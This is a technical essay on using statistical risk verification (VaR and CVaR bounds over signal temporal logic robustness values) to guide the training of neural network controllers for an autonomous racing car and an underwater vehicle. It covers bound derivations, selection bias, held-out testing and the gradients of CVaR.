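# Using Risk Verification to Guide the Training of Neural Network Controllers

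## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A neural network controller is a network that turns sensor measurements into actions, such as the steering angle of a car or the heading of an underwater vehicle. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, in which the network acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward at each step, and is adjusted by an algorithm to increase those rewards. Because no one specifies what the controller should do in each situation, engineers can't look up how it will behave in a rare one. Closed-loop risk verification measures this by running the controller together with the system it controls, scoring how safely each run went, and bounding how bad the worst runs are. "Closed-loop" refers to the feedback between the controller and the system, since each steering command moves the car and so changes what the sensors measure next.

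Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) worked out this kind of verification for neural network controllers in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. At the end of the paper, they suggested feeding the results back into training, but left this as future work.

### Train first, verify afterwards

The suggestion departs from the usual order of work, in which a controller is trained before it is verified. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, followed the usual order with the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car that had to get around a right-angled corner in a hallway. They modeled the car's motion and its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances along a fan of rays. They then trained controllers on the model, tried to prove each one safe there, and drove the real car.

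Their reward gave 10 points for every time step without a crash and subtracted 100 points for a crash. On the straights it also subtracted 0.05 times the square of the steering angle, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify. So verification influenced the training, but only through the designers' judgment, before any verifier had run.

They used Verisig, a formal verifier, which tries to prove a property for every state in a region. Here the property was that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during seven seconds of driving. Verisig completed the proof for seven of the twelve controllers that read 21 lidar rays, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one. An engineer who needs a proof for one of the other five has to change something by hand, such as the reward or the network size, and retrain. Retraining without changes can also alter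 the outcome because training is random. For example, one algorithm produced three controllers of the same design, and Verisig completed the proof for two of them.

In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) write that verification is left until after training because it takes a lot of computation. They also point out that this order can leave the controller without a proof of safety. If the trained controller violates the specification, no sound verifier can prove otherwise, and even if it is safe, a fast verifier may fail to prove it because its bounds are loose.

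A further problem is the verifier's output. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that a typical verifier returns a yes or a no, perhaps with one counterexample (a state or run on which the controller fails), which is too little for an engineer who has to fix the controller. A graded score would be more useful.

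### Scoring a run

Cleaveland and colleagues used the same car but relied on sampling instead of a proof. They simulated each controller many times with random noise on the lidar rays. The simulations used the nominal model, the same set of equations they had trained the controller on. Each run from start to finish is one trajectory.

A trajectory's robustness value, ρ, is the car's smallest distance to a wall minus the clearance the specification requires. If the required clearance is 0.3 m and the car never came closer than 0.5 m, then ρ = 0.2. When ρ is positive, any other trajectory that stays less than ρ metres from this one at every moment also satisfies the specification. A negative value measures how far the car went into the forbidden zone. The cost is Z = −ρ, so larger values are worse and any value above zero is a violation.

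Because the noise is random, Z is random too. A risk measure summarizes Z's distribution as a single number. Two such measures matter here, and both depend on a level β between 0 and 1.

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the cost that a fraction β of trajectories do not exceed:

VaR(Z) = the smallest α such that P(Z ≤ α) ≥ β.

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is, for a continuous distribution, the average cost of the worst fraction 1 − β:

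CVaR(Z) = the minimum over α of { α + E[max(Z − α, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

The second formula gives a tail average because the α that minimises it is the VaR. The expectation then adds up how far the bad trajectories exceed the VaR, and dividing by the tail fraction a = 1 − β averages that excess over the tail. Cleaveland and colleagues used β = 0.9 and 50,000 trajectories for each car controller in each of three lidar models, so each tail held 5,000 trajectories.

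Ten invented trajectories are enough to do the calculation by hand. The required clearance is 0.3 m, and the table lists the trajectories from safest to least safe.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest wall distance (m) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Robustness value ρ | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
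| Cost Z | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

The average cost is −0.16. At β = 0.8, the VaR is −0.08, because eight of the ten costs are at or below −0.08. Both values look safe because they are negative. The CVaR is the average of the two worst costs, (−0.03 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.075. It is positive, so on average the worst fifth of the runs breaks the clearance rule. The long formula gives the same value. With α = −0.08, runs 9 and 10 exceed α by 0.05 and 0.26, and their sum divided by ten runs is 0.031. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 0.155, and adding α gives 0.075.

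Suppose run 10 had hit the wall, with a distance of zero and a cost of 0.30. The VaR would stay at −0.08, while the CVaR would rise to 0.135. This matters for training because the VaR does not depend on how bad the worst runs are. The CVaR does, but eight of the ten runs contribute nothing to its average.

Ten runs are enough only for a risk estimate, which is the sample value with no guarantee. Cleaveland and colleagues add a margin to the estimate to get a certified risk bound, which holds with a chosen probability (95% in their experiments).

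### Requirements that unfold over time

The requirement to stay clear of the walls has to hold at every moment, and checking it takes only one distance per moment. Other requirements involve deadlines. In their second case study, Cleaveland and colleagues had an underwater vehicle follow a pipeline on the seafloor while scanning it with sonar. The sonar works best at distances between L and U, but the vehicle may leave that range, for instance to get around an obstacle, if it returns within T seconds.

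Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its building blocks are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as d < L, where d is the distance to the pipeline. The language joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators over time: G for "always" and F[0,T] for "at some point within the next T seconds". The pipeline requirement becomes

G( d < L ⟹ F[0,T](d ≥ L) ) ∧ G( d > U ⟹ F[0,T](d ≤ U) ).

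This means that whenever the vehicle is too close, it gets back out to L within T seconds, and whenever it is too far away, it gets back in to U within T seconds.

STL also gives every trajectory a robustness value, calculated by replacing "always" and "and" with a minimum, and "at some point" and "or" with a maximum. For the left half of the formula, this means finding the largest value of d − L in each window of T seconds, then taking the smallest of these values over all windows. Suppose L is 10 m, T is 5 seconds, and U is far enough off not to matter. A vehicle that cruises at 12 m and dips to 8 m for three seconds scores +2, because every five-second window still contains a moment at 12 m. If the dip lasts six seconds, the distance stays at 8 m for an entire window, and the score drops to −2.

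The minimum-and-maximum rule approximates a quantity that is hard to compute in general. As Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), the exact quantity is the distance from the trajectory to the nearest one that violates the formula. This is the radius of the widest tube around the trajectory in which everything still satisfies the formula. The approximation never exceeds this distance, so the risk computed from it is at least as high as the exact risk. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas had introduced risk over such values a year earlier, in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021). Cleaveland and colleagues added a neural network controller and a way to bound how much the risk can grow when the same controller runs on a different system.

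### What the 2022 paper proposes

Cleaveland and colleagues say little about training. Early on, they note that a designer may use the estimated risk to redesign a controller whose robustness turns out too small. In the conclusion, they list using the framework "to guide the learning process of NN controllers" as one of three directions for future research. They write in the closing paragraph that they believe information from risk verification may one day guide design and "close the loop between training and verification of NN controllers". They don't give an algorithm or a training objective for doing this.

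The researchers also did not train any controller on the risk estimates. The six car controllers came from two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, with a reward written by Ivanov and colleagues. The four underwater controllers came from TD3 with another handwritten reward, and the researchers changed the safe range in that reward from one controller to the next. They then used risk verification to rank the finished controllers.

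The risk scores differ from those rewards in ways that suggest what the proposal might gain. The car's reward has no term for distance to the wall, so a run that passes one centimetre from it gets the same reward as a run down the middle of the hallway with the same steering, even though their robustness values differ widely. The underwater reward is instead stricter than the STL formula, because it subtracts 100 points for every step outside the range, while the formula permits short excursions. The rewards and the risk measures also combine runs differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected total reward, which averages over good and bad runs, while CVaR uses only the tail of bad runs. A heavy crash penalty also encourages caution, but how much depends on a hand-picked number.

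### How training changes a controller

A controller like the one Cleaveland and colleagues used, with 21 inputs and two layers of 64 units, has roughly 5,600 adjustable weights, θ. Training picks a quantity J(θ) to reduce, for example the average cost over many runs, and computes its gradient ∇J, which lists how fast J changes as each weight changes. It then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇J, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this thousands of times. The gradient is hard to compute because the weights affect the cost only through a whole run. A pathwise gradient traces this effect through the run. The weights change the steering, which changes the car's next position, which changes the next lidar scan, and so on up to the moment of smallest wall distance. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of these changes together, so the simulator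 must have a derivative at every step. A score-function gradient doesn't need those derivatives, so the simulator can be a black box. The controller draws its actions at random from a distribution π that depends on θ, and training uses the identity ∇E[Z] = E[ Z · Σ ∇ log π(action | observation) ], where Z is the cost of a run and the sum is over the steps of the trajectory. In effect, the update makes the actions that occurred in costly runs less likely. The estimate is noisy because it uses the single number Z to credit or blame every action in the run.

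DDPG and TD3 train a second network, the critic, alongside the controller to predict the total reward that will follow an action. They differentiate the critic instead of the simulator, so neither description fits them neatly. After training, engineers keep only the controller.

### Four routes back into training

Cleaveland and colleagues do not specify how verification should guide learning. Related papers describe four ways to do it, which differ considerably in what they require of the verifier.

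The least demanding way to use risk verification is to train several controllers in the ordinary way and keep the one with the lowest risk. Cleaveland and colleagues compared their controllers like this, and so did Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, who picked the least risky of four lane-keeping networks in the driving simulator CARLA. Selection requires one risk value per controller and no gradient. However, it doesn't improve any of the controllers, so if all of them are bad, the selected one will be too.

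Verification results can also determine which states or examples the controller trains on next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe methods that map the whole set of inputs on which a network picks an unsafe action, and they suggest using such maps to direct further training or data collection towards high-risk regions. Speed matters because the verifier has to run repeatedly during training. In a comparison on the VCAS aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while an approximate one covered about 90% of it in 0.3 seconds. These maps concern single decisions, though, and a network can pass at every step and still reach an unsafe state over a long run. Risk verification would supply the worst trajectories, along with the starting positions and noise that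 produced them.

Learning from sampled verification predates the 2022 proposal. Mazouni and colleagues report that Gros and co-workers had used statistical model checking, which simulates a controller many times to estimate whether it satisfies a property, to improve controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The 2022 paper proposes learning from a measure of tail risk over robustness values, but does not try it.

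A third possibility is to put the verification result into the training objective, so that every gradient step reduces it. For risk, this could mean minimising the ordinary training loss plus a multiple of the CVaR. Chaudhury and colleagues do the equivalent with a formal verifier. At each training step, their method computes boxes that are certain to contain every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. The objective penalises boxes that overlap an obstacle or are far from the goal. It also penalises large boxes, because tight boxes make the finished controller easier to verify. This requires the boxes to be differentiable with respect to the controller's weights. A risk term would also need a usable gradient, either pathwise or score-function.

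The most demanding approach trains the controller jointly with a certificate, a function whose properties prove the closed-loop system safe or stable. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory, so the system must settle at the target. A second network learns this function while the controller learns to steer. In the counterexample-guided version, training searches for states where the conditions fail and adds them to the training data for the next round. Chaudhury and colleagues consider it a weakness that it is not obvious which points to sample, or how many, at each iteration. A proof requires a formal verifier and equations for the system, because sampled trajectories can reveal a violation, but no finite number of them can establish that a condition holds at every state.

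The boundaries between the routes are not sharp. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot controllers, has a single heading for both training on a verifier's scores and using those scores to choose training data.

The argument for keeping verification out of training altogether is that a test stays informative only while nobody tunes the controller to pass it. Training on a risk estimate can lower the estimate by fitting the controller to the particular runs in the sample, or to flaws in the simulator, without making the controller safer. A verifier not used in training also remains an independent check for errors introduced during training.

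## Theory: what a risk bound guarantees and what training does to it

A certified risk bound is a procedure that turns the costs of N trajectories into one number, and the guarantee applies to the procedure. If an engineer chooses a controller, then many times over simulates N fresh trajectories with that same controller and computes the number, it will be at least the controller's true risk in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. Cleaveland and colleagues use one procedure for VaR and another for CVaR. Both need costs drawn independently from a single distribution.

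### The bound on VaR

To estimate the VaR at level β, the verifier sorts the sampled costs from lowest to highest and reads off the one at position βN. With 50,000 trajectories and β = 0.9, that is the 45,000th. This value falls below the true VaR in about half of all samples, so a bound has to read further up the list. Cleaveland and colleagues use

VaR(Z) ≤ the smallest α such that F̂(α) ≥ β + c, with c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N ).

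Here F̂(α) is the fraction of sampled costs at or below α, and c is a safety margin. With δ = 0.05 and 50,000 trajectories, c is about 0.016, and the bound is the 45,804th cost in the list.

The π² comes from an infinite sum in the margin's derivation. *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits* (Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2015) derives this margin for choosing among several random options by a quantile of their payoffs. The derivation starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For a sample size N fixed in advance, the probability that the sampled curve F̂ differs from the true one by more than c at any point is at most 2·exp(−2Nc²). The paper's algorithm keeps sampling until it can decide, so the guarantee must hold at every sample size at once. Each sample size N is therefore allowed a failure probability of 6δ/(π²N²), and these probabilities sum to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9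 + … = π²/6. Setting 2·exp(−2Nc²) equal to 6δ/(π²N²) and solving for c gives the formula.

The bound is looser because it allows this freedom, even for a verifier that decides on 50,000 runs beforehand and does not use it. The effect is greatest when there are few runs. If β + c exceeds 1, no sampled cost ranks high enough to serve as the bound, and the formula returns infinity. At β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a finite bound needs at least 889 runs. In the preprint, Cleaveland and colleagues also report tests of the underwater controllers with only 300 runs in a physics engine. At that size c is 0.161, so their formula gives no finite VaR bound at β = 0.9. At β = 0.99, a finite bound would need about 139,000 runs, more than the 50,000 car runs.

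Better bounds exist. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, keep the guarantee at every sample size but let the margin depend on the level. This helps because F̂ fluctuates less near the ends of a distribution than in the middle. Their simplest margin is

1.5·√( β(1 − β)·ℓ ) + 0.8·ℓ, with ℓ = ( 1.4·ln ln(2.1N) + ln(10/δ) ) / N.

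At β = 0.9 it gives a finite bound from 272 trajectories, and at 50,000 trajectories it is 0.006 instead of 0.016.

If the engineer fixes the number of trajectories N in advance, the simplest upper bound on the VaR is the largest cost in the sample. A trajectory's cost is below the VaR with probability at most β, so all N costs are below it with probability at most β^N. The largest cost is therefore at or above the VaR with probability at least 1 − β^N. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) states this as a theorem and also uses it to search for controllers. Keeping the failure probability below 5% takes 29 trajectories at β = 0.9 and 299 at β = 0.99.

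The sample maximum is a poor choice of bound when there are many runs. The largest of 50,000 costs is a 95% confidence bound on the VaR at level 0.99994, which may be far above the VaR at level 0.9. For a fixed N of 50,000, an ordinary binomial calculation gives roughly the 45,110th smallest cost as a 95% confidence bound on the VaR at level 0.9.

### The bound on CVaR

CVaR is harder to bound from samples than VaR because it depends on how large the worst costs are. A disaster that happens once in a million runs will probably not appear in a sample of 50,000, but if its cost is high enough, it can raise the tail average by any amount. Without other assumptions about the distribution, a bound on CVaR therefore needs a cap b that no trajectory's cost can exceed. For the racing car, b is the cost of hitting the wall, which is 0.3 when the required clearance is 0.3 m.

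The recipe comes from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*. Write the sorted costs as Z(1) ≤ … ≤ Z(N), put the cap at the end of the list as Z(N+1) = b, and let a = 1 − β be the tail fraction. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR(Z) ≤ b − (1/a) · Σ ( Z(i+1) − Z(i) ) · max( i/N − ε − (1 − a), 0 ), with ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N and δ is at most 0.5. Each term takes the gap between two neighbouring costs and multiplies it by how far the sampled curve, lowered by the margin ε, rises above 1 − a. The formula starts from the worst case, in which the whole tail sits at the cap, and subtracts whatever the sample rules out.

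When ε is smaller than a, the sum simplifies to

[ ε·b + (a − ε)·T ] / a,

where T is the average cost of the worst fraction a − ε of the sampled trajectories. So the bound behaves as if the sample had missed a share ε of the very worst runs, and charges each of them the full cap. Since b and ε don't depend on the controller's weights, training on the bound would push down nearly the same tail average as training on the plain estimate.

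Cleaveland and colleagues define CVaR with 1 − β as the tail fraction, but their preprint's version of this bound uses β where the tail fraction belongs. Setting β = 0.9 would therefore bound the average of the worst 90% of runs, which can be far lower than the average of the worst 10%. The original paper also contained errors. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, Thomas (2020) withdraws the claim that the upper bound does not depend on the cap. The upper bound does not need a lower limit on the cost, however.

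A hypothetical example shows how much the cap matters. Suppose the cap is 0.30 and, in the worst tenth of its runs, the car always clears the wall by 10 cm more than required, which gives each of those runs a cost of −0.10.

| Trajectories N | Margin ε | Share of the tail charged at the cap | Bound on CVaR (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.071 | 71% | +0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 17% | −0.03 |
| 50,000 | 0.0055 | 5.5% | −0.08 |

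The controller is the same in every row, but 300 runs are too few to certify it. The bound drops below zero only at about 2,400 runs. For the ten invented runs in the previous section, the margin is larger than the whole tail, so the bound equals the cap.

Because the bound divides by a, the verifier also needs many more runs at extreme levels. When the tail shrinks tenfold, it needs a hundred times as many runs to keep the cap's share of the tail constant. An older bound by Brown grows only with 1/√a, as Thomas notes, so neither bound is always tighter, although Thomas and Learned-Miller found theirs tighter in most of their tests. Brown's bound requires the cost to be continuous and bounded above and below. A car that hits the wall always has a cost of exactly 0.3, so the cost distribution of a controller that sometimes crashes isn't continuous, and Brown's bound doesn't strictly apply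 to it.

A cap is harder to justify for the underwater vehicle, which could drift far from the pipeline. A cap derived from the vehicle's top speed and the length of a run would be loose. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) replaces the cap with assumptions about how quickly large costs become rare. Even for heavy-tailed costs, a limit on one of the distribution's moments is enough, provided the estimator cuts off extreme values. An engineer would still have to justify that assumption for their system.

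The next table gives the smallest number of trajectories at which each bound is informative when δ = 0.05, meaning that the VaR bound is finite and the CVaR bound is below the cap.

| Bound | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, formula used by Cleaveland and colleagues | 889 | about 139,000 |
| VaR, Howard and Ramdas | 272 | about 3,045 |
| VaR, largest cost in the sample, Akella and colleagues | 29 | 299 |
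| CVaR, Thomas and Learned-Miller | 150 | 14,979 |

### Choosing a controller with the same trajectories

All these figures are for a controller that the engineer chose before simulating the trajectories. If the engineer used the trajectories in choosing it, the guarantee can fail badly.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 finished controllers, and each of them breaks the clearance rule in 12% of its runs. That is more than the tail fraction of 10%, so each one's VaR at β = 0.9 is above zero and none of them should pass. The engineer simulates each controller 29 times and uses its largest cost as the bound. The probability that a given controller has no violations in 29 runs is 0.88^29, or about 2.5%, which is within the 5% that the guarantee allows. But with 1,000 controllers, about 25 will have no violations. If the engineer keeps the controller with the lowest bound, it will almost certainly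 be one of these, and the engineer will have a 95% certificate for an unsafe controller.

To get a valid bound for the best of K controllers, the engineer need only compute each controller's bound with δ/K in place of δ. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, so all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, including the one for the chosen controller. Szörényi and colleagues use the same division in their algorithm for choosing among K options. It works even when the bounds depend on one another, so the engineer can test all the controllers with the same starting positions and noise.

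Because δ enters every formula through a logarithm, dividing it by 1,000 has a modest effect. The sample maximum requires 94 runs per controller instead of 29. At 50,000 runs, the VaR margin of Cleaveland and colleagues grows from 0.0161 to 0.0181. The CVaR margin grows more, from 0.0055 to 0.0100, which loosens the bound in the car example by 1.8 cm, from −0.078 to −0.060. One can therefore select the least risky of several finished controllers and still have a sound guarantee, with only a slightly looser bound or a few dozen more runs per controller.

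Gradient training can end at any setting of the weights, rather than at one of K listed candidates, and the trajectories influence which setting it reaches. The number of settings is still finite, since a computer typically stores each weight in 32 bits. A controller with 5,600 weights has 2^179,200 possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 124,000. Dividing δ by the number of settings would give a valid CVaR bound for whatever controller training produced, but at β = 0.9 the bound would stay at the cap until N reached about 6.2 million. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats all settings equally, although training explores only a tiny fraction of them.

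This form of the problem arises when training reuses one fixed set of starting positions and noise sequences. Reinforcement learning more often simulates new runs during training. The controller at update 500, for example, is fixed before its batch of runs is simulated, so a bound from that batch is valid for it. The update then uses the batch to help choose a new controller, which the bound does not cover. Stopping as soon as a bound falls below zero also brings back the selection problem, with the successive controllers as the candidates.

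Dividing δ by the number of tests works here too. With 10,000 updates and a test after each, the sample maximum at β = 0.9 needs 116 runs per test, or 1.16 million in total, compared with 29 for a single test at the end. The bounds by Howard and Ramdas allow an engineer to stop sampling whenever the result looks good, but only for a growing sample from one distribution. They don't solve this problem because each update gives the controller a new distribution of costs.

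### Keeping trajectories back for the last test

The simplest remedy is to finish training, freeze the weights, simulate new trajectories and compute the bound once. Because the controller is fixed before the new trajectories are simulated, the proof applies exactly as it would to a controller designed by hand. This holds whether or not training used a risk estimate, and however badly the controller overfitted. An overfitted controller will usually get a poor bound, but the chance that its true risk exceeds the bound is still at most δ. In a simulator, a few hundred or even 50,000 extra runs take little computation compared with training.

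Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, build this separation into the learning procedure. They use one part of the data to find a candidate and another to test it, and they return the candidate only if it passes. Safety here is a property of the algorithm, which must have only a small probability of returning a controller that violates the requirement.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Its algorithm starts with an existing controller and splits runs recorded with it into a training set and a test set. It makes several gradient updates on the training set, then uses the test set to compute an upper bound on each of k safety costs, using δ/k for each. If all the bounds are below their thresholds, it returns the new controller. Otherwise it makes more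 updates, and after L failed rounds it returns the old controller.

The experiment used a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for 200 steps while staying near a target, with five training runs for each setting. With a well-chosen step size, the paper's algorithm and an ordinary policy gradient method both improved steadily, and the ordinary method was faster. With a step size ten times larger, the ordinary method's safety cost swung wildly, while the cost under the paper's algorithm kept falling with only small fluctuations. In this small task, the algorithm's test therefore protected the controller from bad updates but slowed learning. The safety cost was an expected value, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform with a tail risk.

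The guarantee is weaker than the theorem suggests, because the theorem divides δ among the k costs but not among the rounds of training. When a candidate fails, the algorithm trains further and tries again on the same test set, which gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass by luck. This would be easy to correct, because the updates use only the training set. The test set therefore affects which candidate the algorithm returns, but not what the candidates are, and replacing δ/k with δ/(kL) would cover all L of them.

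Their statistical test also has a weakness when failures are rare. It uses Student's t, which assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed and sets the margin from the spread of the sampled costs. If no test run contains a violation, the average, the spread and the upper bound are all zero, no matter how few runs there were. But 28 clean runs are not enough to rule out a 10% violation rate at 95% confidence, by the argument behind the sample maximum.

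Repeated attempts need a correction even if each one uses new test trajectories. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe controller, the chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts passes one is 51%. An engineer who doesn't know how many attempts will be necessary can divide δ among them, with half for the first attempt, a quarter for the second, and so on. For the sample maximum at β = 0.9, the first attempt then needs 36 runs, the second 42 and the tenth 95. Each attempt needs only a few more runs than the one before, but the correction works only if the engineer counts every attempt, including informal ones such as changing the reward after a glance at the test results.

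Later candidates also depend more on the test set when the test returns more information. A score or the worst trajectory gives the next round of training much more to adapt to than a bare "fail" does. A reusable holdout limits this leak. The program compares a candidate's average score on the training runs with its average on the held-out runs. If the two are close, it reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out runs. If they differ, it reports the held-out score with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such disagreements. The same test data can then be used for many more queries. When the data come from a simulator, simulating more is usually simpler. The technique seems more relevant to runs on real hardware, where each trajectory takes time and may damage something.

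### Training on the bound itself

Holding data back has a cost, since the held-out runs can't help to improve the controller. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by staying valid for trajectories that training has already used. Majumdar and colleagues apply them to robots under the name PAC-Bayes control. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

The method works with a probability distribution over controllers. Before looking at any data, the engineer chooses a distribution P over the weights, called the prior. Training then produces another distribution Q, and the robot draws its weights at random from Q. For a cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a standard version of the bound is

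true average cost under Q ≤ sampled average cost under Q + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N / δ) ) / 2N ).

The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every Q at the same time, so training can search for the Q that minimizes the right-hand side and the result is still a valid bound. Dividing by K makes a bound looser with each additional controller that training could have chosen, whereas here the loosening due to training depends only on how far Q moved from P.

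The formula bounds an average, but it can also be used to bound CVaR, which is a tail average. CVaR is the minimum over α of α + E[max(Z − α, 0)] / a, so this expression is an upper bound on CVaR for any α. If the engineer fixes α in advance and knows the cap b, max(Z − α, 0) lies between 0 and b − α, and the PAC-Bayes bound applies to it after rescaling. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, 2020) also reduces estimating CVaR to estimating an expectation, and obtains a bound that is small whenever the sampled CVaR is small.

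The method is likely to work poorly when training shifts the weights far relative to their spread. Take the car with α = −0.1, a cap of 0.3, a = 0.1 and 50,000 trajectories, and let P and Q be normal distributions with the same spread σ but different means. If training shifts the mean of each of the 5,600 weights by a tenth of σ, the divergence is 28 and the margin adds 7.7 cm to the bound. If it shifts each mean by a full σ, the divergence is 2,800 and the margin is 67 cm, which makes the bound worthless because the cap is only 40 cm above α. A larger σ would reduce the divergence, but it would also make the controller's weights more random and probably make the car drive worse.

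So the prior P has to be good already. One way to get a good prior is to train a controller on some of the trajectories, centre P on it, and use the rest for the bound. This loses part of the benefit of not having to set trajectories aside, because only those that did not shape the prior can be used in the bound. For a controller that trains in a simulator, a final test on fresh trajectories is much simpler and gives a tighter bound, which applies to a single controller instead of a random one. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when trajectories are hard to collect and the designer can't spare any for a separate test.

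### The case for an independent verifier

A final test on fresh trajectories fully addresses the concern that training has tuned the controller to its test, provided that the engineer counts the attempts. But it does not address a stronger argument for keeping the verifier separate.

Every risk bound in this section applies to the distribution that the simulator produces and the cost that the specification defines, and both can be wrong. For example, the lidar model might omit glass doors, or a formula for "stay clear of the walls" might omit one wall. A controller trained with an ordinary reward may reach such a gap by accident, but training to reduce the measured risk will push a controller towards it, because driving where the model or formula omits a danger lowers the score. The final test uses the same model and formula, so it will repeat the error in all 50,000 fresh runs, and its 95%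 confidence level accounts only for sampling error.

This worry also applies to proofs. Reusing a formal verifier does not make its results less reliable, as reusing a test set does, because a correct proof covers every state in the region no matter how many controllers failed before. But the proof is about the equations the engineer supplied, and training against the verifier can exploit an error in those equations just as easily.

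The final test's independence depends on what it shares with training, which an engineer can decide. Training can use risk estimates from one simulator, while the final test uses either another simulator, with a specification that a different person wrote, or the physical car. The test remains independent as long as none of its results are used in training. However, someone has to build this second system, and it can't be used to improve the controller.

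Leaving the verifier out of training doesn't guarantee that verification is independent of training either. An engineer who verifies a controller, sees it fail, changes the reward and trains again is also feeding the result back, only more slowly. An automated loop optimizes the measure much harder than a person who retrains a few times, so it is more likely to exploit flaws in the model. But it can also record every test it runs, which makes it possible to correct for repeated attempts.

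The argument for independence is therefore a good reason to withhold one verifier, with its own model and trajectories, until the end, but a much weaker reason to keep risk information out of training altogether.

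## Theory: why risk bounds are hard to differentiate

Training a controller on risk requires the gradient of the risk value with respect to the controller's weights. This gradient passes backwards through the risk measure, the robustness value of each run, the simulated trajectory and finally the controller. The controller is easy to differentiate because training libraries do this routinely for neural networks, but each of the other stages can shrink the gradient, make it noisy or set it to zero.

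### The gradient of CVaR

With tail fraction a, CVaR is the minimum over α of α + E[max(Z − α, 0)] / a, a form that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. The minimizing α is the VaR. A small change in the weights shifts both the distribution of Z and the VaR, but the shift in the VaR has no first-order effect on CVaR, because the derivative of the expression with respect to α, 1 − P(Z > α)/a, is zero at the VaR. One can therefore hold α at the VaR and differentiate only the expectation.

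If the simulator has derivatives, each run has a slope ∇Z, which lists how fast its cost changes with each weight. The slope of max(Z − α, 0) is ∇Z when the run costs more than α, and zero otherwise. Dividing by a gives the pathwise gradient:

∇CVaR = E[ ∇Z | Z ≥ VaR ].

The gradient of the tail average is the average gradient of the costs of the runs in the tail. Hong and Liu (2009) prove this in *Simulating Sensitivities of Conditional Value at Risk* under three conditions. A small change in a weight must change the cost by at most a proportional amount, the VaR must be differentiable, and the probability that a run's cost exactly equals the VaR must be zero.

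Without simulator derivatives, the score-function identity applies to max(Z − α, 0) in place of Z. Write S for the sum of ∇ log π(action | observation) over a run. Then

∇CVaR = E[ (Z − VaR) · S | Z ≥ VaR ].

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived this formula for rewards, where the bad tail is the lower one.

In the ten-run example from the first section, a is 0.2, the VaR is −0.08, and runs 9 and 10 exceed it by 0.05 and 0.26. The pathwise estimate is the average of their slopes. The score-function estimate is (0.05·S₉ + 0.26·S₁₀)/2, so run 10 counts about five times as much as run 9. If run 10 instead hits the wall, its smallest distance is zero and stays zero under a slightly different steering command, so its slope is zero and it adds nothing to the pathwise estimate. Its weight in the score-function estimate rises, because it now exceeds the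 VaR by 0.38. The pathwise formula is still correct on average, since runs that barely miss the wall supply the slope, but a batch may contain few of those runs.

Subtracting the VaR is essential because S does not average to zero over the worst runs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting any constant from the cost is safe because the average is over all runs, where S does average to zero. Adding 100 to every cost leaves the true gradient of CVaR unchanged, but applying the ordinary formula to the worst runs would give an estimate that changes by 100 times the average of S over those runs. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error from applying the formula this way can be arbitrarily large.

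### Small batches and flat tails

Only about aN of N runs contribute to either estimate. With a batch of 100 runs and a = 0.1, ten runs determine the update, so it is roughly as noisy as an ordinary training update with a batch of ten. For very small tail fractions, Tamar and colleagues use importance sampling, which simulates bad outcomes more often than they really occur and reweights them to compensate.

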